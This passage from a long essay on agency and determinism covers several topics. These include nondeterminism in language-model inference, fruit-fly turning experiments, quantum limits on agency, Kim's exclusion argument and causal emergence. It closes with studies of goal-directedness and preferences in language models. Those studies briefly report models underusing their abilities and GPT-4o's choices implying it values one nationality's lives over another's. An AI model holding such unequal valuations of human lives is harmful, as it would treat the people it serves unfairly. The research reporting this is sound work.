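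The real cause is that a server handles many users' requests in batches, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers, a, b, c and d. If there is only one request, the chip splits the sum between two of its processors and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each processor already has enough work, so a single processor adds the numbers in sequence, as ((a + b) + c) + d. With 0.1, 0, 10^20 and −10^20, the split sum gives 0.1 and the sequence gives 0.

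Rounding errors in real models are much smaller than this, but they can change which token a model picks when two have nearly equal scores. Thinking Machines gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". After that, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

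One such difference is enough to change the rest of an answer, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two versions of an answer often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch they usually had almost nothing in common. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that rounding noticeably changes probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly affects those near 0 or 1.

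Thinking Machines fixed the problem by rewriting the basic operations so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. All thousand answers were then identical. The fix makes the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. According to Gond and colleagues, two popular programs for running language models have adopted the method, but developers mostly use it for debugging and checking. Zhao and colleagues get repeatable answers with less overhead by padding every batch to the same size while the model generates its answer. Their guarantee covers only one combination of hardware and software, since a different chip may do the arithmetic differently.

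These variations do not show that the server has more than one possible next state. Thinking Machines stress that a server gives exactly the same answers when it receives exactly the same requests from all its users. Other people's requests are part of its input, although no single user can see them. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), even a request that the server handled alone could get a different answer depending on whether earlier work on the same text was still in memory. An AI agent's behaviour also depends on websites, databases and the time of day. A user who sees a chatbot answer the same question in two ways has kept only the question fixed, not the other inputs or the system's state.

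### Fruit flies in a white drum

Biologists who study spontaneous behaviour have the same difficulty. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) tried to remove every outside cause that might make a fruit fly turn. They glued each fly to a hook inside a blank white drum, where it could beat its wings but stayed in place. A sensor measured the twisting force whenever the fly tried to turn, and nothing the fly did changed what it saw. Thirteen flies each flew this way for 30 minutes. Flies in two other groups of thirteen could turn the drum, which had a single stripe on its wall for one group and an even pattern for the other.

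The flies kept turning even when there was nothing to see. If brain noise had triggered the turns at a steady average rate, as radioactive decay triggers the clicks of a Geiger counter, there would have been fewer long gaps between turns. Maye and colleagues then simulated noise whose rate varied at random, which did produce long gaps. But shuffling the order of the flies' gaps destroyed a pattern in the data, while shuffling the simulated gaps made no significant difference. Earlier turns therefore seemed to influence later ones in the flies. More elaborate chains of random processes had some memory of this kind, but not enough to match the flies.

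Finally, Maye and colleagues used part of each record to forecast the rest. Nonlinear models, in which effects need not be proportional to their causes, forecast more accurately than linear ones. The researchers concluded that the turns came mainly from an unstable nonlinear process in the brain, with some added noise.

Maye and colleagues call the flies' behaviour "indeterministic", by which they mean unpredictable. They say the processes behind it may well be deterministic, as in the chaotic rule 4x(1 − x). The experiment is good evidence that flies do more than respond to stimuli, but it is no evidence that their future is open. It does not prove determinism either. Maye and colleagues say they have excluded all essentially random models, but they tested only a few kinds. Their simulated fly could produce realistic turns or the nonlinear pattern, but not both at once.

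Some behaviour that looks spontaneous has outside causes. Censi, Straw and colleagues (2013), in *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila*, reconstructed what flies saw as they flew freely. A single feature of the visual scene explained 93 per cent of their decisions to turn. Without the reconstruction, many of those turns would have looked spontaneous, though the result is little evidence about flies in a blank drum.

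### Noise in nerve cells and differences between identical animals

Nerve cells are noisy. *Stochasticity in action potential backpropagation*, a 2026 paper, attributes much of this noise to the release of chemical signals between cells and to ion channels, proteins that open and close to let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. The noise limits how precisely neurons can signal, though it may also help the brain represent uncertainty. But neuroscientists use "noise" for any variation their models leave out. *Noise and vestibular perception of passive self-motion*, a review of the sense of balance, lists thermal, quantum and fluid fluctuations as sources of noise, of which only the quantum ones are standard candidates for true chance.

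Genetically identical animals also behave differently when researchers raise them alike. *What makes each of us unique?* describes experiments in which Klaus Gärtner split early embryos in two and placed the halves in different surrogate mothers. Genes and shared environment left 70 to 80 per cent of the variation in body weight unexplained, and the review attributes this remainder to chance during development. But the remainder includes the effects of everything the researchers did not measure, so it cannot show that any of the variation is due to true chance.

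Newer studies have traced some of the differences to their causes. Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2025), in *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, let nearly identical flies choose between two unpleasant smells. Differences in the responses of certain cells in the smell pathway explained about a fifth of the variation in the flies' preferences. The amount of a protein at the connections to these cells also partly predicted which smell a fly preferred. Churgin and colleagues do not know what made the connections differ, but their suggestions range from thermal fluctuations to the amount of food in the container.

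For *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) filmed 107 young Amazon mollies, fish that produce clones of themselves, for twelve hours a day during their first four weeks. The identity of a fish's mother explained about 66 per cent of the variation in swimming speed, even though the mothers were also clones and had lived in similar conditions. The mother's own swimming speed made no difference, so the cause may be something like hormones or nutrients in the egg. The mother's identity explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in time spent near shelter. Gallagher and colleagues accept that small genetic differences may remain and that nobody can give two fish exactly the same experience.

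None of this work separates true chance from unmeasured causes. A direct test would require putting the same animal into exactly the same microscopic state twice and seeing whether it did the same thing. Statistical tests on behaviour cannot replace this experiment, because pseudorandom numbers can pass them even though a fixed rule produces those numbers. Physics has not settled whether true chance exists either. Experiments on entangled particles rule out deterministic theories in which all influences are local, but not Bohmian mechanics, which is deterministic and allows nonlocal influences.

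If quantum events involve true chance, collisions between molecules probably amplify it enough to affect when some ion channels open. The same physics applies to the electrons in a computer chip, but engineers design chips so that small fluctuations almost never change a 0 to a 1. Whether a neuron close to its threshold fires, however, may depend on a few channels. Brains may therefore be more sensitive than chips to microscopic events, although a chip with a noise circuit is also sensitive to them.

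### Why an agent needs information it can copy

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) argue in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* that a purely quantum system could not be an agent. They require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to work out the consequences of each possible action, and reliably carry out the best one. For example, someone deciding whether to walk to work or take the bus considers the forecast and the timetable, imagines each journey, and picks the better one.

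Building the model means copying information from the surroundings, and comparing actions means copying the model, so that the person can try walking in one copy and the bus in another. But the "no-cloning theorem" says that no process can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose a device correctly copies the two basic states of a quantum bit, |0⟩ and |1⟩. A quantum bit can also be in a combination of the two, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Quantum processes are linear, which means that a combination of inputs gives the same combination of outputs, so the device produces:

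α|00⟩ + β|11⟩

Two real copies would be:

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩

These are the same only if α or β is zero. Trying one action, undoing it and then trying the next does not help, because undoing a quantum calculation erases its result.

Adlam and colleagues then suppose that the surroundings happen to supply as many identical copies as the agent needs. The agent can test each action on its own copy, but linearity also prevents any quantum operation from always comparing the results and carrying out the better action. In general, the agent applies a mixture of both actions. Imperfect copying is possible, but the copies get worse as their number grows. On a scale where 1 is a perfect copy and a random guess averages 1/2, the best method scores 5/6 for two copies and approaches 2/3 for many.

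They conclude that agency needs "classical" resources, meaning stable information that a system can copy freely. Such information appears when a quantum system interacts constantly with its surroundings, as everything the size of a brain cell or a memory chip does. Computers meet this requirement very well.

Adlam and colleagues allow an agent to choose deterministically or partly at random, but not entirely at random, so their argument is not about determinism. The systems they exclude are deterministic, though, since chance enters standard quantum mechanics only with measurement. The argument covers only agents that deliberate. A bacterium probably has no model of the world to copy, so a supporter of the self-maintenance view can accept the result and still count the bacterium as an agent.

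Accounts of undetermined choice face a problem if they place quantum randomness within deliberation. The philosopher Robert Kane, for example, holds that it can enter while a person is torn between two options and still trying to choose. Adlam and colleagues ask how someone in a quantum combination of intending A and intending B could begin to consider C, which would require a new copy of the model. A random draw at the end of ordinary deliberation avoids this problem, and engineers could easily build one into an AI agent.

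### Two agents with different random numbers

Suppose a company uses two AI agents to fix software bugs. They have the same model, instructions, tools and temperature, and both pick their tokens by random draws. One gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator and the other from photons at a half-silvered mirror. Nobody could tell from their work which agent uses which source.

| Position | Agent with pseudorandom numbers | Agent with quantum numbers |
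|---|---|---|
| Hofkirchner | Not an agent, because it is strictly determined | An agent only if it selects its responses itself |
| Agency incompatibilism | Cannot act, because its next step is already settled | Could act, but only if it meets further conditions, such as Steward's requirement that it have a body |
| Self-maintenance | Not an agent, because it does not maintain itself | Not an agent, for the same reason |
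| Dennett | An agent if treating it as having goals predicts its behaviour well | An agent on the same condition |
| List | Has options if the best explanation of its behaviour requires them | Has options on the same condition |

Hofkirchner can no longer object that the quantum agent's random numbers are computed. He could say that the photons, rather than the agent, select its response. This is plausible, because nothing in the bug report affects the photons. But the pseudorandom agent may fail to select its responses for the same reason, in which case determinism is not what disqualifies it.

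The case is also awkward for agency incompatibilists. Suppose the company records the quantum numbers and later feeds them to a third identical agent working on the same bug with the same files. If the arithmetic is also the same, the third agent repeats every step the quantum agent took, including its mistakes and corrections, but the recording now settles those steps in advance. If the quantum agent met all the other conditions for acting, an incompatibilist would have to say that it acted and that the third agent did not.

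Steward could accept this, since in her view an agent has to settle something that was not settled before. The two runs differ in the way that rolling a die at each turn of a game differs from drawing cards from a pack shuffled beforehand. Players may care about the difference if somebody could look at the pack, but it does not affect how well they play or why they make their moves.

### If brains are as determined as chips

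If neuroscientists established that a brain's complete state and inputs allow only one next state, Hofkirchner would have to deny that people are agents or stop requiring agents to have several possible responses. Steward would face a similar choice, because she argues that determinism is false because actions exist. It is much easier to believe that acting does not require an open future than that nobody has ever acted. Potter and Mitchell would lose only one of their eight criteria, and the others would still separate organisms from most machines.

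Discovering that brains are determined would not undermine Dennett's account of agency or those that tie agency to self-maintenance. List's account requires only that some brain states matching the same psychological description lead to different actions, which is possible in a determined brain.

If brains instead turned out to be undetermined, strictly determined machines would differ from them in that respect, but the agent with the photons would not. Engineers could remove the difference by adding a quantum generator to a machine, so it cannot separate organisms from machines in general.

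## Whether goals cause anything when the parts already fix the outcome

Organisms and machines face another problem, whether or not physics determines their futures. If the molecules of a bacterium or the circuits running a chess program already account for everything it does, its goals may cause nothing, like the shadow of a moving car, which follows the car but pushes nothing. Philosophers call such a by-product an epiphenomenon. A system whose goals were epiphenomena would hardly be an agent, even if it were useful to describe it as one.

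### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave this worry its best-known form. He was writing about minds and brains, but his argument applies just as well to a chess program that takes an undefended queen:

1. The program's goal of winning is not the same thing as the state of its circuits, because the program could have the same goal on a different chip.
2. The goal depends on the circuits, so it cannot change unless they do.
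3. The state of the circuits is enough to cause the move.
4. If one property is enough to cause an effect, no other property that depends on it in this way also causes that effect.
5. So the goal does not cause the move.

Philosophers say that the goal in step 2 "supervenes" on the circuits. Step 3 follows from the principle that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) calls the completeness of the physical. Step 4 is Kim's exclusion principle. Without it, every move would seem to have two sufficient causes, as if two marksmen always happened to hit the target at the same instant.

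The argument applies even if the circuits fix only the probability of each move, because the goal would still have nothing to add. An AI agent that got its random numbers from photons would therefore face the same problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument also threatens every other property that different physical states can realise, including those that biologists and geologists study. Some philosophers take this as a sign that the argument is wrong, since hardly anyone doubts that erosion shapes valleys. Others reply that we still have to explain how such properties can cause anything.

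One way out is to reject step 1 and say that, in this computer, the goal is identical to the state of the circuits. But then two copies of the program on different chips would not share a goal. Another way out is to reject step 4. When a man treads on a woman's toe, both he and his foot hurt her, and nobody thinks of them as rival causes. Likewise, the goal's power to produce the move might be part of the circuits' power to produce it. This would make the goal a cause, but it would not explain why anyone should mention the goal rather than the circuits.

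### Causes that make a difference

List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, also reject step 4, on the grounds that being enough for an effect is not the same as causing it. In their view, a cause F makes a difference to its effect G, which requires two conditionals to be true:

If F is present, G is present.

If F is absent, G is absent.

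Each conditional must hold in the situations most similar to the actual one. Suppose a drug cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 milligrams or more, and a patient takes 150 milligrams and recovers. "A dose above 50 milligrams" is too vague to be the cause and fails the first conditional, because 100 milligrams would not have worked. "A dose of exactly 150 milligrams" is too specific and fails the second, because 200 milligrams would also have worked. "A dose of at least 150 milligrams" meets both.

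The program's goal of winning also meets both conditionals. With that goal it takes the queen, and with the goal of losing it would not. The exact voltages in its circuits fail the second conditional, because the program would still have taken the queen if they had been slightly different. So the goal caused the move and the exact voltages did not, although they were enough to produce it.

According to List and Menzies, the cause of an action can be a higher-level state such as an intention, a lower-level state such as a pattern of neural firing, or both. If a monkey makes a peculiar movement only when its neurons fire in one particular pattern, and the same intention can occur with other patterns, then the pattern causes the movement, not the intention. The answer depends on the system, so finding it takes evidence.

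Kim thought of a cause as producing its effect, not merely making a difference to it. List and Menzies reply that this notion is unclear, and that producing an effect cannot mean being sufficient for it. A man who takes contraceptive pills is certain not to become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. The comparison is a little unfair to Kim, since the currents in a chip, unlike the pills, contribute to the outcome. Even so, difference-making seems more relevant to agency. Someone who wants the program to spare the queen has to change its goal, and changing a voltage by a thousandth of a volt will not help.

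Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, objects that an overly specific cause can sometimes meet both conditionals. In one example, scientists have trained a pigeon to peck at red things. They choose at random between a crimson disk and a blue one, draw the crimson disk, and the pigeon pecks at it. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and the pigeon would not have pecked. The disk's being crimson therefore counts as a cause, although the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red. Jäger would add a test of whether the pigeon would have pecked at a disk that was red but not crimson.

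This does not threaten the program's goal, which meets the conditionals either way. Jäger's other objection, that the verdicts depend on which situations count as most similar, is harder to answer. List and Menzies leave the standard of similarity partly open, saying it varies with the context and the science concerned.

Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to fix a bug that makes an online shop charge tax twice, and the agent corrects the tax calculation. The goal of fixing the bug caused the correction if the agent would have made much the same correction with a different random seed, and would have left the code alone without that goal. But the goal may not have caused the agent to open one file before another, because a different seed could have reversed the order.

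The example suggests a tension between two of List's conditions for free will. Causal control requires that the same beliefs and desires lead to the same action in all the most similar situations, while alternative possibilities require that they could have led to a different action. List could say that the alternative is possible but remote, as it was for Luther, or that the options are open only until the agent forms an intention. Both answers are consistent, but under either one, having open options adds nothing to the agent's control.

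### Control variables

*campbell's causal control criteria* (2009) describes an Oxford talk on the philosopher John Campbell's approach to mental causation, which uses the idea of "control variables". A radio's volume knob is a simple example, because turning it has a large and regular effect on the loudness and changes little else. A list of the positions of all the radio's electrons would be far more detailed but useless for controlling the sound. Campbell argues that a psychological state may be the control variable for a person's behaviour even if no physical state is, and even if physics is deterministic.

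The AI agent's task is much like the knob. If the developer asks it to correct the delivery charges instead of the tax, its edits move to a different part of the code, and it is easy to predict where from the change in the request. Changing the seed may also change what the agent does, but not in any regular way. Nobody could say that raising the seed by one will make the agent open the next file. The seed can therefore make a difference to a particular step without being a control variable, but the two conditionals do not include this distinction.

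Neither test shows that the agent has a goal. A thermostat's dial is an excellent control variable for room temperature, and the developer's request would affect the agent's output whether or not the agent wanted anything. The tests support only the conclusion that if a deterministic machine has goals, determinism among its parts does not stop those goals from making a difference.

Campbell's *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology* builds on the idea that one thing causes another if changing the first from outside would change the second. Critics object that no experiment can isolate a goal's effect, because nobody can change a goal without also changing the brain or circuits on which it depends. But a volume knob controls the sound even though nobody can turn it without moving its atoms.

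### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to measure how much causal influence each level of a system has. He developed the theory of "causal emergence" with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in 2013, and told Quanta Magazine in *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) that it was a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real".

The theory originally used a quantity called effective information. An experimenter sets the system to each of its possible states equally often and records what happens next. Effective information is the number of bits that the state the experimenter set, C, gives about the next state, E:

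EI = H(E) − H(E|C)

H(E) is the uncertainty about the next state before anyone knows which state the experimenter set, and H(E|C) is the uncertainty that remains once that state is known. In a strictly deterministic system, the state the experimenter sets fixes the next one, so H(E|C) is zero.

Consider a system with four states, in which 1, 2 and 3 all lead to 1, and 4 leads to 4. If the experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, the next state is 1 three quarters of the time and 4 the rest:

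EI = ¾ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂ 4 = 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits

Now group 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A and call the remaining state B. A leads to A and B leads to B. Setting each of these half the time gives:

EI = ½ log₂ 2 + ½ log₂ 2 = 1 bit

Although every step is determined, the coarser description scores higher because three of the four states have the same effect. The detailed description therefore includes differences that don't affect what happens next.

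No such gain is possible if every state has its own distinct successor. If 1 leads to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 back to 1, all four next states are equally likely, so the effective information is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A description with three states can have at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and one with two states at most 1 bit. In general, n states with distinct successors have log₂ n bits of effective information, which is more than any description with fewer states can have.

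This matters because the laws of classical mechanics never lead from two different complete states of a closed system to the same state. When a chip overwrites a 0 or a 1, the bit ends up the same either way, but the difference survives in the heat the chip gives off. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, accepts that causal emergence would vanish in a complete model of a universe like this, but argues that causation would lose its meaning there too, because nobody could intervene from outside. The gains therefore apply to descriptions of open systems such as chips and brains, not to physics as a whole.

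### Which interventions to count

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that the gain is an artefact. Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, discusses a larger version of the same example, with eight states, and objects that the experimenter changes the interventions between the two calculations. Setting the four states equally often puts the system in A three quarters of the time, but the second calculation puts it there only half the time. The gain disappears if both descriptions use the same interventions:

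| How often the experimenter sets each state | Four states | Two states |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 a quarter of the time each, so A three quarters and B one quarter | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each and 4 half the time, so A and B half each | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compared the top left of this table with the bottom right. Aaronson adds that someone who knows the complete state must be able to predict the future at least as well as someone who knows only a coarser one, because they can work out the coarser state from the complete one.

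Hoel defends giving equal weight to every state within a level. An experimenter who wants to know how strongly a light switch controls a bulb tries both positions, without weighting them by the number of atomic arrangements that realise each. That is sensible practice, but it does not show that the coarser description contains information that the finer one lacks.

The revised theory of 2025 depends less on this choice. It starts from how sufficient and how necessary a cause c is for its effect e:

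sufficiency = P(e | c)

necessity = 1 − P(e | not c)

In the four-state system, every state is fully sufficient for its successor. But the necessity of state 1 is only 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, because two of the other three states also lead to state 1. States 2 and 3 also have a necessity of 1/3, and state 4 has a necessity of 1, so the average is 0.5. In the two-state description, both A and B are fully sufficient and fully necessary. Hoel's score is the average sufficiency plus the average necessity, minus 1, so it rises from 0.5 in the four-state system to 1 in the two-state description.

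Aaronson's objection does not remove this gain. However often the experimenter sets A, nothing else leads to A, and as long as at least two of states 1, 2 and 3 are in use, none of them is fully necessary. But the score no longer suggests that the higher level has extra power over the future. It expresses much the same idea as List and Menzies's second conditional. Being in A rather than B makes a difference, but being in state 2 rather than 3 does not.

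The new theory credits each level with what it adds to the score, whereas in the earlier one the level with the most effective information could displace all the others. If the experimenter first groups 1 with 2 and then adds 3, the score goes from 0.5 to 0.67 to 1, so the four states get 0.5, the first grouping 0.17 and the second 0.33. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the method to every possible grouping of a system's states. There are 15 groupings for four states and 4,140 for eight, and most are as useless as a description that lumps together random parts of different transistors.

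Nobody could check every grouping of a chess program's states, so we don't know how high its goal would score. A high score would not show that the program was an agent, since state A scores perfectly without wanting anything. The theory also fits awkwardly with List's account of free will. A description scores higher if it leaves less open about what comes next, but List's account needs a description that leaves several actions open.

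### A second law for goals

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, doubt that measures of information can show that a goal does any work. They begin with a proof that resembles Kim's argument. Let x be the state of the parts and X a higher-level state that depends on it by a fixed rule, X = b(x). Suppose that X influences what the parts do next:

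x(t+1) = p(x(t), X(t))

Replacing X(t) with b(x(t)) gives:

x(t+1) = p(x(t), b(x(t))) = p′(x(t))

The equation no longer contains the higher-level state, and Ohmura and colleagues conclude that states obtained by coarse-graining alone are epiphenomena. This doesn't follow, because a quantity can make a difference even if it can be eliminated from an equation. For example, a complete description of a radio's atoms need not mention the position of the volume knob, but turning the knob still changes the volume.

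They propose to give the higher level a law of its own, in what they call a dual-laws model. Imagine two neural networks, F and G, whose connections belong to the lower level. The higher level holds a string of symbols, c, that sets a target for them, such as the equation FG = GF, which says that applying the networks in either order gives the same result. The lower level adjusts the connections to reduce the error, meaning the difference between the two sides of the equation. Meanwhile, the string changes by a separate rule P. In simplified form:

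x(t+1) = p(x(t), error(c(t), x(t)))

c(t+1) = P(c(t))

The parts (x) do not fix the target (c), so the target can change while the parts stay the same, and the new target then sets the parts moving. Ohmura and colleagues identify P with the "I" that starts an action. They accept that it is not yet clear how such a system would arrive at meaningful goals.

The model is consistent with strict determinism because both lines are next-state functions, so each combination of x and c has exactly one successor. Besides the deterministic parts, it has a second set of variables with its own deterministic law. A heating system with a timer that lowers the target temperature at night has a similar structure.

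But the model does not escape Kim's argument. A real machine has to store c somewhere, perhaps in a memory chip. If x includes the state of that chip, then c depends on x after all, and the proof eliminates it. If x leaves the chip out, x is not the complete physical state, which explains why it does not fix c. And if c had no physical basis, something non-physical would be moving the parts, which contradicts Ohmura and colleagues' claim that their model keeps physics causally closed. They have described a useful way for one part of a machine to set goals that another part pursues, but the circuits of both parts still suffice for everything the machine does.

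### Strong downward causation

In a weak sense, downward causation is common, as when software directs the currents in a chip. Some emergentists believe in a stronger kind, in which the whole makes its parts behave in ways that the parts' own laws would not produce. In the chess program, this would require a transistor to switch on below its threshold voltage because the program's goal was to capture the queen. In the Game of Life, it would require a dead cell beside a glider to come alive with only two live neighbours.

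Strong downward causation would break determinism among the parts, because their state and their own laws would no longer fix what they did next. But the system as a whole could still be strictly determined. If the whole always influenced its parts in the same way, and its state depended on theirs, then eliminating X by substitution would again give a single rule for the next state. Steward would therefore need more than strong downward causation to secure an open future.

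Emergentists who accept this kind of causation deny that physics is complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some see signs of it in chemistry, and others think minds fill gaps that physics leaves. Their critics reply that physicists have explained a huge range of events without needing a distinctively mental cause.

It is hard to dispute that a computer's parts fix the outcome. Engineers can test whether each gate in a chip responds only to its inputs, and they would replace a chip with a gate that did not. If a goal could cause something only by overriding the laws that govern the parts, the chess program's goal would cause nothing. But nobody has shown that the goals of bacteria or people override those laws either, so this standard gives no reason to think that organisms' goals have effects and machines' goals do not.

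## What current AI systems show, and when to attribute goals to them

Even if a machine's goals can have effects in a deterministic world, the machine must have goals to be an agent. Since 2025, researchers have looked for goals in language models by measuring how hard the models work at a task, testing whether their preferences are consistent, and examining what happens inside them as they act.

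### Ability and effort

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to tell these apart. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

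Each result is an average over many runs. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give towers of 15 centimetres, and the model's abilities would allow 17. If it manages 16, it scores 0.5. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

The hard part is estimating what a model's abilities would allow. In the tower task, the blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. Each measurement has a random error, typically about a tenth of the height, but the model can measure any number of times. Everitt's team first asked each model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 choices of blocks with errors of that size and compared the resulting towers with those the model built. In a harder task, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height while the environment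 replaced about a fifth of its actions with random ones.

Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them measured each block less often when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so the score seems to reflect something fairly stable about each model.

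These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The test also covers only the goal in the prompt. If developers have trained a model to keep its answers short, it may be pursuing brevity rather than neglecting its task when it stops measuring early. A high score is not enough for agency either, since a thermostat uses every ability it has and would presumably score 1.

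### Preferences nobody asked for

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that were not in the prompt. They used 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They then gave each event x a "utility", a number for how much the model values it. Because a model's answers can vary, each utility has an average μ and a variance σ²:

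P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x and y have the same average, the formula predicts that the model will choose each half the time. If x's average is higher by an amount equal to the square root in the denominator, it predicts that the model will choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Utilities of this kind fitted the choices of larger models better. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three pairwise choices are cycles. The largest models produced cycles less than 1 per cent of the time. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60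 per cent of the time. Some of the implied values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Some goal will fit almost any fixed record of behaviour, so it matters whether the fitted preferences carry over to new cases. Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote weaker and stronger versions of 100 of the descriptions, making a seven-step ladder from each. For example, a model that prefers curing a mild disease to opening a museum should also prefer curing a deadly disease to opening the museum. They compared each step with 30 other statements and checked whether strengthening the ladder's statement ever made the model less likely to choose it.

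On average, the models passed this test in only 59.5 per cent of cases. Scores ranged from 10 per cent for a model with only basic training to 80 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 when it reasoned before answering. The models recognised the order of the steps: when they compared two steps directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time. Larger models were not consistently better, but reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three versions of GPT-5.4. The test is strict, because one small dip counts as a failure, and the models' choices mostly moved in the right direction. The models seem to have rough preferences rather than a precise scale of values.

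A system's preferences should also affect what it does to satisfy them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, told seven models that if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version and low in the other. Other models then judged the writing without knowing which version it came from. The writing for the preferred outcome won 51 per cent of the comparisons, which is no better than chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. A plain instruction to try hard improved the writing in 25 of the 28, so the models could write better but did not do so for outcomes they claimed to prefer.

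Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found stronger signs of preference by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. Given a shorter and a longer version of the same task, the models chose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than for creative work of similar length, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. As far as anyone knows, no developer set out to train this dislike of tedious work, which is commercially undesirable.

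The more capable models in this study also had fewer preference cycles. This does not contradict Ajavi's results, because a model can rank a fixed set of options consistently and still respond erratically when someone changes how good one of them is.

### Inside the model, and over long tasks

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal workings of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to move one square at a time through a map with walls to reach a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the map made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a particular layout. But a key that opened nothing distracted the model, which picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, perhaps because keys usually matter in the games described in its training text.

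The researchers then trained a small separate network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the numbers inside the model. The probe's estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average. About 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. Many of its mistakes therefore look like sensible steps based on an inaccurate map of the maze, as one would expect of something that acts on beliefs and a goal.

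However, a probe can find information that the model does not use. To test for causes, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal numbers with those for a map where the goal or the model was in a different position. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced numbers in every layer at once, and they regard the causal link as an open problem.

An AI system may not keep the same goal throughout a long task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "goal drift" to mean that a temporary subgoal replaces the overall goal. For example, an agent may keep searching for information it already has, or an agent that checks other agents' work may reject answers that are good enough. Because a model's earlier output becomes part of its later input, small departures from the goal can build up. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*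 (2026) cites evidence that models may become less consistent over an exchange and that prompt wording also affects their behaviour. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) cites studies in which the characters that models play become closer to an average personality as the text gets longer.

Drift limits how far ahead anyone can predict an agent's behaviour from the goal in its instructions, but it does not show that the agent had no goal to begin with. People drift too, for example when they look something up for work and are still reading about something else an hour later.

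### What the five positions can make of the results

None of these findings would change Hofkirchner's view, since he holds that a strictly determined model with perfectly stable goals would still not select its responses, and that unstable choices would not be evidence of an open future. Agency incompatibilists can say the same. Ajavi's team ran their models at temperature zero and Wang's team used random draws, but neither experiment tests whether a model's complete state allows more than one action.

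Dennett's followers can use nearly all the evidence, because it concerns how well goals predict behaviour. The request in the prompt predicts much of what a model does, especially when we also know how much effort the model usually makes. Preferences from a questionnaire predict the model's other answers to the questionnaire fairly well, but not the quality of an essay it writes.

List's account requires evidence that a system's goals make the difference to its actions. In the writing competition, the outcomes that models claimed to prefer failed this test. The user's request clearly makes the difference to what a model does, but a thermostat's dial does the same for the thermostat, so this does not show that the model wants anything.

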